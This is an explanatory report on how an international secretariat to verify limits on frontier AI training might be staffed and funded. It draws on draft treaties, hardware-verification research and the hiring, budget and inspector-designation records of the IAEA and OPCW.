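# Staffing and Funding an International AI Verification Secretariat

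## What a verification secretariat is and where its people and money come from

A verification secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty body that checks whether the parties do what they promised. A director-general leads it, and it answers to the member states collectively. Secretariats already monitor nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Researchers and officials have called for treaties or agencies to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but none exists.

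Setting up a verification secretariat would pose two practical difficulties. Most specialists in advanced AI and its chips work for the companies and governments that the secretariat would inspect. The states with the most AI to inspect are also among the richest, so they would probably pay the largest shares of its budget and could hurt it most by not paying.

### Why a limit on AI would need technical staff

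*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It compares a lack of verification to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other. A state that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped training powerful models has little reason to stop training its own.

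The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed such a limit in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a training run (the computation that produces a model) in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low by present standards, since by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

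Enforcing limits like these starts with tracking chips, because inspectors cannot check a data centre they don't know about. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, so inspectors could count new chips near where they are made. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers, with much of the work given to member states' intelligence and police agencies. A secretariat would still need staff who can match an inventory to invoices and judge whether a site's electricity use fits the chips it has declared.

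The same draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen of them at half that speed would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The rule thus protects the upper limit well but the lower one poorly. A hundred such clusters working together could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if the links between them didn't slow them down. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss, and they infer that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Covering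 more sites would add to inspectors' work.

Locating a chip does not reveal what it computes. The same chip can run a finished model for customers (inference) or train a new one, and the draft agreement treats these uses very differently. Scher and colleagues propose starting with continuing physical access to the chips for inspectors and later relying more on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could fit to existing machines. These would record energy use and traffic between chips but could not show what the chips were computing.

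Experts disagree widely on how soon better verification devices could arrive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to total impossibility. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can run checks without exposing private data. The disagreement matters for staffing because working devices would shift the need towards a smaller group of hardware-security specialists. If the devices failed, human inspectors would have to do the job at a great many sites. Those inspectors would see commercial and military secrets, so every member state would care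 who employed them.

Reviewing declared training runs is more like the work of a licensing office. Under one model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the declared hardware, data and software add up to the stated amount of computation. Few people outside the leading developers have trained models of that size. Reviewers could not examine the finished model instead, because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to support reliable verification. Better algorithms also extract more capability from the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the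 thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

States could do some of this without a secretariat. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and Scher and colleagues would support independent checking by the United States and China alongside the work of a common technical body. That option suits two powers with large intelligence services but offers little to other states. Chesterman and Hall (2026) observe in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully, and these states could hardly inspect another country's data centres by themselves.

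### Three bodies for comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors return to the same industrial facilities year after year, which makes the agency the closest precedent for long-term monitoring of data centres.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the destruction of chemical weapons since 1997 and inspects private chemical plants that make lawful products. An AI verification secretariat could draw on its experience with commercial secrets and outside laboratories.

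The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty has never entered into force, so the Commission is an example of how states can fund and operate a monitoring system before the underlying treaty takes effect.

### Four sources of staff

The core of a secretariat is its employees, who are international civil servants. The organisation hires and pays them and bars them from taking instructions from any government. Their main advantage is independence. They also build up experience, so an inspector who knows a site notices when something has changed. But public pay scales and slow hiring can keep out the people the work requires. An engineer who can train a large model or examine a chip for tampering can usually earn much more in industry, and machine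 learning skills go out of date quickly when people stop using them.

Secondment avoids part of the pay problem. A government or company lends an employee to the secretariat and often keeps paying the salary. A specialist who works inside an international body at a member state's expense is called a cost-free expert. The secretariat gains current skills at little cost to its budget, but it also takes on people with divided loyalties. They expect to return to the lender, which may recall them in the middle of a dispute. The risk is acute for AI because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Those two countries and their companies would be the most likely lenders and also the main subjects of inspection.

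For tasks that need many people for a short time, a treaty body can keep a roster of trained people with other jobs whom it can call up for inspections. A roster costs far less than a standing force of the same size, but it works only if employers release their staff at short notice and people who inspect for a few weeks a year keep in practice. Many candidates for an AI roster would work for developers, cloud companies or chip makers, so the secretariat would have to keep some of them from inspecting their employers' competitors.

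Outside laboratories supply expertise and equipment that a treaty body would struggle to maintain alone. A designated laboratory is certified to analyse samples for the body, which can send the same material to several laboratories and compare the results. To maintain standards, the organiser of a proficiency test sends laboratories samples whose contents only the organiser knows. However, governments run or finance many of these laboratories, and a state under suspicion may reject a result from a rival's institute. The secretariat also has to share confidential material with the laboratories. In AI, the closest equivalent to a pool of candidate laboratories is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes. Chesterman and Hall note that its members are already developing shared methods of measurement, though testing a model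 with its developer's help is easier than catching a developer who cheats.

### Four sources of money

Treaty bodies usually rely on assessed contributions, the shares of the regular budget that member states are legally bound to pay. Every member pays something, no donor chooses what its share will buy, and the secretariat can plan ahead. But members do not always pay on time. Overdue contributions, or arrears, can leave a body unable to meet its payroll, as the cash crises of 2026 showed, and the working capital fund, a cash reserve that covers spending until contributions arrive, can run out. Members can also legally limit a secretariat's budget by holding it to zero real growth, which means it rises only with inflation, or to zero nominal growth, which means it stays fixed in money terms and buys less as prices rise.

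Voluntary contributions, also called extrabudgetary funding, supplement the regular budget. A donor can pay for a new laboratory or monitoring tool without waiting for the whole membership to agree. But donors often earmark the money for purposes they choose and can stop giving at any time, so a secretariat that uses it to pay for core inspections lets donors set its priorities.

A treaty can also require inspected parties to pay for their inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires states that possess chemical weapons to meet the costs of verifying their destruction. Income then rises with the workload, and states with nothing to inspect do not subsidise those with a lot. However, inspected parties can dispute the charges. Worse, the charges encourage concealment, because a developer that hides a data centre avoids both the inspection and the bill.

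The last option is an industry levy, a compulsory charge on companies. It is an earmarked levy if the law reserves the proceeds for one purpose. A compute levy would fall on AI chips, their use or the facilities that house them, and whichever it falls on is the levy base. AI companies spend heavily on chips, so even a low rate might raise a lot, and the money would not depend on a yearly vote in the parliament of the largest member. However, national authorities would probably still have to collect the levy, and they could withhold the money. Also, if a treaty limiting AI reduced chip sales, a levy on those sales would raise less just as the secretariat had more to check.

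Funding and staffing decisions affect each other. A secretariat short of dues will find it hard to refuse experts whom a government offers for free, so a budget shortfall can weaken its independence even if no member planned it.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Political interest has grown quickly. At the 2026 United Nations General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned at the session that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

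The proposals differ in what the agency would do and which states would start it. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on an earlier UN advisory body on AI, want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain scientific evidence, support common testing standards and help governments regulate. It would not license every model, and it would do far less than police a halt. They would start with a coalition of willing states rather than wait for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues put those two countries in charge from the beginning, and concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A coalition without the two countries could start sooner, but it would have no right to enter the most important data centres and would lack two large sources of experts and dues.

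Support has also come from people with experience of older treaty bodies. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former director-general of the OPCW, write that governments have managed global risks before and must now do the same for AI. The lawyers Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on frontier development can be open to verification and independent audit.

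Official steps have been more modest. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but leaves oversight to national authorities. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They create no new body for this and speak only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The published list of signatories includes neither the United States nor China. By 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and proposed making market access conditional on the principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief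 Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These appeals did not start treaty negotiations, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

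The United States and China have kept to bilateral talks. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Military AI is a hard subject for inspectors. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more verifiable after five years of work.

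### The available evidence

No AI inspectorate exists, so the evidence on how to staff and fund one comes from proposed designs and from similar work in other fields. Draft treaties set out untested budgets and staffing rules. The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO have long records of hiring and late payment, but they have not had to compete for machine-learning engineers. Two UN commissions in Iraq assembled expert inspectors quickly, under postwar Security Council mandates that an AI treaty is unlikely to copy. Public AI bodies provide pay and hiring data for the relevant profession, although most of them advise or test by consent and do not inspect rival states. Field exercises and blind laboratory tests measure skill only under conditions that an organiser has prepared. International levies on other industries show whether companies pay, but they apply to products such as oil that are easier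 to define than computing power. Estimates of what a compute levy would raise depend on guesses about future chip sales and about how many companies would move or hide their chips to avoid it.

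## What paper designs say about the work, headcount and cost

Researchers have designed treaties, agencies and inspection methods for AI, some in great detail. These designs usually cover legal powers and technology more fully than staff and money. The few clauses on staff and money differ a lot, and they would largely determine whether a secretariat could act against its most powerful members.

### Two versions of one treaty

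MIRI, the institute behind the training limits described above, has published two versions of its treaty. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Both include the training limits and organize the technical staff into seven divisions for jobs such as chip tracking and legal compliance, but they differ on who pays and who inspects.

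The website draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, to which every party pays dues. The dues follow a scale based on the one the UN uses to divide its own costs, with a floor and a ceiling set by a 15-member Executive Council. The floor means that even the poorest members pay something, and the ceiling limits how far the agency depends on any one state. A conference of all the parties, with one vote each, adopts the budget. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the Executive Council but no veto there, and appointing or dismissing the director-general takes a two-thirds majority.

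On paper, these rules protect the secretariat well from any single government. They also let many small contributors outvote a few large ones on the budget, which gives the large ones a reason to withhold their dues.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, only Executive Council members pay. At first these are the United States and China, and they set the scale of payments themselves. The Council decides by consensus, so either state could block a budget increase. Either could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which is the secretariat in this plan. If the two paid equal shares and one defaulted, the secretariat would lose half its income. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper allows that the Council may never grow beyond these two members.

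Both states could easily afford this arrangement, each would badly want to know what the other was doing, and smaller countries could join for free. But a body funded by two states would find it hard to accuse either of cheating. The two powers' own parallel checks would partly make up for this, but other members would have no such fallback.

The rules for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP differ in a similar way. In the website draft, a developer's government reports the run to the agency, whose own staff review the code and get supervised access to the data. The staff keep what they learn confidential unless they find a violation. In the paper, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side can refuse. The Technical Body also passes information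 about declared runs to both governments. According to MIRI, representatives of the signatories would staff the division that decides which research to restrict.

These inspectors would act for their governments, which international civil servants must not do. Two rival countries might insist on this arrangement because neither would have to rely on an outsider's judgement. A third country would be worse off, because its developers would need permission from two foreign governments, and either might delay a training run to protect its own companies.

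A staff shortage would have opposite effects under the two versions. In the website draft, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period by giving notice, so overworked reviewers could let a dangerous run through by missing a deadline. In the paper, a lack of inspectors would delay lawful work. The load might be heavy, since a data centre with 1,600 H100s running at half speed could finish almost fifty runs of 10²² FLOP every week, and each run just above the threshold would need two signatures.

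The reviewers who sign off would have to read training code well enough to recognise a disguised forbidden method. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Good reviewers would probably have to come from that group.

### Agencies that start small

Both MIRI versions need a working inspectorate almost immediately, because parties have only 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A slower route comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It has five phases:

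1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network.
3. Governments turn the results into common standards at AI summits.
4. An International AI Agency starts to monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' published policies with outside findings and by trying out remote checks.
5. The agency tries out data-centre inspections.

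This slow approach is modelled on the IAEA, which agreed its standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded.

Such an agency could put off most of its hiring. The early phases use national institutes' existing staff, and the British and American institutes had agreed to explore staff exchanges when Belfield was writing. Even in the last phase, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only a random sample of chips or racks. The domestic rules that the agency would harmonise apply above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit, so it would have far fewer training runs to review than under MIRI's proposal.

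An agency that grows out of national institutes would save money, but it may inherit their employees on loan, and seconded staff have divided loyalties. Belfield thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. The agency could then recruit from countries that already share secrets, but it would have no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes starting an institution without governments. Philanthropists would give tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts, full time and in one place, for three years, after which the UN could take over the institution. The experts would help legislators write compatible laws, work on technical standards and build a prototype licensing system for AI, but they would not carry out inspections.

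Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that the media owner Ted Turner promised for UN causes in 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The gift shows that private money can reach an international body when a large member refuses to pay. It is weaker evidence for an inspectorate, because a donor cannot give inspectors the right to enter a data centre. Large gifts can also make an organisation dependent on its donors. In 2018–2019 the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million, second only to the United States with $893 million. Harris and Deb concede that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and want checks on donors' power. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so the case for philanthropic funding comes partly from someone who has worked in philanthropy.

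The sum is small for a government but large for this kind of donor. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. A $50 million institution would cost about half of what those foundations spent on AI governance in those six years. Spread over 55 experts and three years, $50 million comes to about $300,000 per expert per year, including travel and meetings.

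### How far devices could replace people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts about ways to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, three that use devices and three that use people. The table gives the paper's account of each layer, except for the last column, which is an inference about staffing.

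| Layer | How it works | Unfinished research or main weakness | Likely staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Ways to check disguised code and to match a finished chip to its design; secure designs that chip makers adopt | A few hardware-security specialists |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Suitable taps; proof that a cluster ran only the declared work; small computing clusters that both sides trust | Installers and data analysts |
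| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Tests for code and data built to fool the repeat run; models of expected power use; tamper-proof enclosures | Installers and data analysts |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees of AI projects report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | A small team to protect sources and assess reports |
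| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Success depends on how well people lie | Many interviewers with technical knowledge |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | Other states cannot easily check the findings | Mostly national agencies |

Baker and colleagues judge that the three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Cheats could probably evade the other three until researchers solve the problems in the table. Most of the people involved are AI industry employees who would supply information, so not all three layers would need a large secretariat. Interviews would need the most staff. Devices would save the most labour in monitoring chips day to day, though someone would still have to install them, check for tampering and interpret the results.

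A treaty that came into force soon would have to rely mainly on physical inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year. Inspections could begin at once, with inspectors checking a random sample of the declared chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The paper estimated that chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away, and that a secure processor added to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

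Most of the mechanisms the paper reviews needed years of research, but it stresses that more access can often make up for missing technology. A state that wants an early agreement must therefore accept more inspectors in its data centres.

Scher and Thiergart's proposals also affect whom a secretariat needs to hire. One promising method limits the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that each group can run a finished model but the groups cannot efficiently train a new one together. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code. A network engineer could check such limits, and network engineers are much easier to find than people who have trained frontier models.

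More recent work gives little reason to expect devices to take over quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters inside chips that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years from a serious start. These figures come from an earlier study, so they do not independently confirm the older estimates. Ansari also reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to fool it.

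If these estimates are right, a secretariat would need the most inspectors in its first years. Fixed-term contracts would suit that pattern better than permanent posts, though they might make it harder to recruit people who have secure jobs.

### Inspection costs compared with the IAEA's

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used three measures to compare the direct costs of inspecting AI chips with those of the IAEA's inspections. Baker, who later led the six-layer study, concluded that the costs of chip inspections would be lower or roughly similar, with "roughly similar" meaning less than ten times as large. The comparison predates most of the current expansion in AI computing.

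The first measure is the number of inspections. According to Baker, the IAEA carries out 2,900 a year, and there are 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which would hold cutting-edge AI chips. Even several visits a year to each site could therefore stay within the range states already accept for nuclear plants.

The second is the number of items that inspectors examine. They would not have to look at every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random from a state's declaration and ask to see those chips. If *N* is the total number of chips, *M* the number a cheat would have to remove and *p* the desired chance of catching at least one gap, the necessary sample is

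*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must examine about 2.3 × *N*/*M* chips. Baker assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips (*N*), far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips (*M*) for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year.

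The number of chips inspectors must sample depends heavily on the size of the violation. If the world has 10 million AI chips, each as fast as an H100, inspectors need to sample only about 2,300 to catch the removal of 10,000. But 64 H100s running at half speed for a year can reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and catching the removal of 64 chips takes a sample of about 360,000. Baker's reassuring comparison therefore applies to rules on very large projects but not to a treaty as strict as MIRI's, which would have to rely more on cameras, seals and informants.

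The third measure is lost production. Baker estimates that IAEA inspections interrupt nuclear output worth about 0.002% of gross world product. Checks on AI chips would interrupt 0.006%, even on the extreme assumptions that AI chips produce the world's entire output and that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Downtime is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though Baker warns that all of these calculations are extremely rough.

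### An illustrative headcount

A simple formula turns a plan for inspections into a number of staff:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year

These inputs are illustrative, not a forecast. A secretariat that visited 300 sites six times a year, with teams of four spending five days on each visit, would need 36,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, with the rest going to travel, training, reports and leave, it would need 360 inspectors. Their 1,800 annual visits would be fewer than two-thirds of the IAEA total that Baker used.

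Some sites might need inspectors all the time, because Scher and colleagues expect early verification to require continuing physical access to chips. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works fewer than 40 of them after leave and sickness. Two such posts at each of 50 sites would need 500 people. If those 50 sites are among the original 300 and no longer need visits, the other 250 sites would need 300 visiting inspectors, bringing the total to 800. Because permanent presence takes ten people per site and visits take 1.2, a secretariat would have to reserve permanent presence for the few sites where a violation would matter most.

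The number of sites is the hardest input to estimate. Baker's range is 100 to 1,000 sites, which would require 120 to 1,200 inspectors if everything else in the first calculation stayed the same. That range is now more than three years old, and Baker cited an analyst who said that the number of large data centres had doubled in the previous five years. The number of sites also depends as much on the treaty's rules as on construction. According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100-equivalents, so a limit at that level would cover many sites that are not large data centres.

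Both MIRI versions let the secretariat order a state to move its chips into fewer facilities. Facilities might also have to be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. These requirements would give the secretariat some control over its staffing costs. States would probably resist, because concentrated chips are easier for an enemy to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage because it would deter a state from breaking the agreement.

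A $50 million budget for Harris and Deb's institution implies a cost of $300,000 a year per expert. If inspectors cost the same, 800 of them would cost $240 million a year. This very rough estimate leaves out monitoring equipment, laboratories and the specialists who would review training code. Inspectors would also travel more than policy experts do, and the salaries needed to attract them could be higher or lower.

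No such agency exists yet, so no one has been able to compare these plans with actual spending. The five-day visit in the example is a guess, and if visits took ten days, the same 300 sites would need 720 inspectors. Pilot inspections could replace some of the guesses with measurements, but they could not show whether enough specialists would take the jobs or whether a state that was hiding something would keep funding the inspectors.

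## How the IAEA recruits and keeps safeguards inspectors

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years, so its records can be used to check some of the guesses in the paper designs. Its Department of Safeguards does the inspecting ("safeguards" are the checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons). In 2023, according to the IAEA, the department had 848 staff from 95 countries, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in voluntary contributions. It carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days.

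The workload has changed little since then. The IAEA counted 3,155 verifications and 14,777 field days in 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states for 2025. Massimo Aparo, the head of the department, told the IAEA's news service that the load "will only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power.

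### Inspectors and other staff

Published counts of IAEA safeguards inspectors range from about 275 to 800. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an article reposted by nuclear-news, gives "some 800", while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. According to the IAEA's own magazine, the safeguards department has about 870 people, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites. The figure of 800 is therefore roughly the size of the whole department, and the figure of 350 may include people who are qualified to inspect but seldom travel.

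The safeguards department employs about two other people for each inspector. Technicians maintain some 1,400 surveillance cameras, laboratory staff analyse samples, and analysts compare what states declare with satellite images and trade records. Proposed designs for AI verification mostly leave out these support staff. If the illustrative AI secretariat with 360 inspectors needed them in the same proportion, it would have about 1,140 staff in total.

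### What a field day costs

Dividing the department's spending in 2023 by its days in the field gives an average cost:

(€162 million + €28 million) ÷ 14,302 days ≈ €13,300 per field day

Each field day cost about €11,300, counting only the regular budget. The IAEA counts travel and rest days as field days, so a day spent inside a plant cost more. One verification cost about €60,600 on average, including voluntary contributions.

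These averages cover the whole system of cameras, laboratories and analysts as well as the inspectors' own time. An extra day in the field would cost the agency far less than €13,300, because it already has that system. A new secretariat would have to build it first.

The IAEA spends about €690,000 a year for each of its 275 safeguards inspectors. At that rate, 800 AI inspectors would cost about €550 million a year, more than twice the $240 million implied by the budget of Harris and Deb's proposed institution. Most of the gap comes from equipment and support staff, which the lower estimate omits.

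The IAEA's record also changes the estimate of how many inspectors an AI treaty needs. The example in the previous section assumed 100 field days per inspector per year, but the IAEA's average is about 52. The example also allowed 20 inspector-days per visit, while an IAEA verification takes about 4.6. With 52 field days per inspector, 1,800 data-centre visits a year would need about 160 inspectors if each visit were as short as the IAEA's, or about 690 if each took 20 inspector-days.

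The higher number is the better guide to the early years. IAEA visits can be short partly because equipment monitors facilities between visits. In 2024, 167 facilities sent data to the agency remotely. Inspectors at data centres would at first have no comparable network of trusted devices.

The IAEA still needs inspectors despite remote monitoring. It estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, roughly the time that five inspectors now spend in the field in a year. The savings have probably grown as more sites have been connected, but the total number of field days has not fallen sharply.

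### From vacancy notice to first inspection

The IAEA usually advertises inspector posts at grade P-3, the middle of the UN system's five main professional grades. Applicants typically need an advanced degree in a subject such as nuclear engineering, physics or chemistry and at least five years of relevant work. Many have worked at a reactor, a fuel plant, a laboratory or a national regulator. The agency can therefore hire people who know the technology and teach them how to inspect it.

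The IAEA's statute requires it to put competence and integrity first when hiring, but it must also consider members' financial contributions and the importance of recruiting from as many regions as possible. For candidates from countries with little nuclear industry, it runs a nine-month traineeship, which has taken 191 people from 75 states since 1983. The eight trainees in 2024 came from countries including Togo, Namibia and Jordan. These figures come from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to member states. The traineeship is mainly meant to train people for work in their own countries, but it also increases the number of people who understand inspections.

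A newer scheme, TechTrack, is meant to widen the pool of candidates for junior technical posts. The department wants to create up to 20 positions at the two lowest professional grades and is asking donors to pay for them. People of more than 100 nationalities have applied, but the regular budget doesn't cover the posts.

New inspectors start with a six-month introductory course of ten modules. Eleven people completed it between July 2024 and June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025. Over those twelve months the department ran 78 training sessions for staff, 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly in member states' nuclear facilities. Inspectors need to practise in real plants, so the IAEA relies heavily on governments to provide the sites and many of the instructors.

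Completing the course does not entitle anyone to enter a plant. Each inspector also has to go through a procedure called designation:

1. The Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, approves the official as an inspector.
2. The director-general sends the state to be inspected the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications.
3. The state accepts or refuses. The standard safeguards agreement gives it 30 days to reply. In states with an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, three months of silence count as consent.
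4. The state issues a visa.

If these steps come after the course, an inspector is unlikely to visit a site in the first seven months of work. New inspectors then normally accompany experienced colleagues before leading an inspection themselves.

A state doesn't have to give a reason for refusing an inspector, and it can withdraw its consent later. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director-general can take the matter to the Board. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. According to the agency, they made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it.

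The right to refuse inspectors gives states some protection against spies, and few would accept inspections without it. But it also lets a state exclude the inspectors who know its programme best. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this risk by allowing a state to object to an inspector only before it has been notified of an inspection. An AI treaty could copy that rule with few drawbacks.

Countries' refusals to accept certain inspectors could do more damage under an AI treaty, because so many of the experts come from the United States and China. Suppose that 40% of the inspectors were American and 20% Chinese. If each country refused the other's nationals and the secretariat never sent people to inspect their own country, only the remaining 40% could inspect either country. The secretariat would need to recruit heavily from other countries, even if their candidates had less experience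 of frontier AI.

### Fixed terms

Most professional staff at the IAEA have fixed-term contracts. The first usually lasts three years and can be extended, normally to a total of no more than seven, though the agency can make exceptions. This limit regularly opens posts to candidates from other countries and brings in people with recent experience. It also stops a government from keeping one of its nationals in a sensitive post for decades.

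The agency loses experience when inspectors leave. The introductory course takes up about 7% of a seven-year stay, but about 17% of a three-year one. Departing inspectors also take with them knowledge of particular sites, which their successors can recover only partly from files. And if everyone has to leave after seven years, everyone eventually needs another employer, and an inspector who hopes to work for a company or government may hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

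The training figures suggest that many IAEA inspectors stay longer than the normal seven-year limit. If 275 inspectors all left after seven years, the agency would need about 39 new ones a year. Two training courses of eleven people would supply 22, enough to sustain a force of that size only if inspectors stayed 12 or 13 years on average. One year's figures may be unusual, and some recruits, such as returning inspectors, may not need the course. But in 2005 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the IAEA faced a staffing crisis because many inspectors and safeguards managers were about to retire. An inspectorate with a strict seven-year limit would not face so many retirements at once.

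The OPCW started with a firmer rule. Its member states decided that it should not offer lifetime careers, and in 2003 they limited most professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years of total service. In 2011, when the United States and Russia were about to miss the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, member states let the director-general keep some staff longer if they were needed to inspect the destruction. The OPCW has since also rehired former inspectors.

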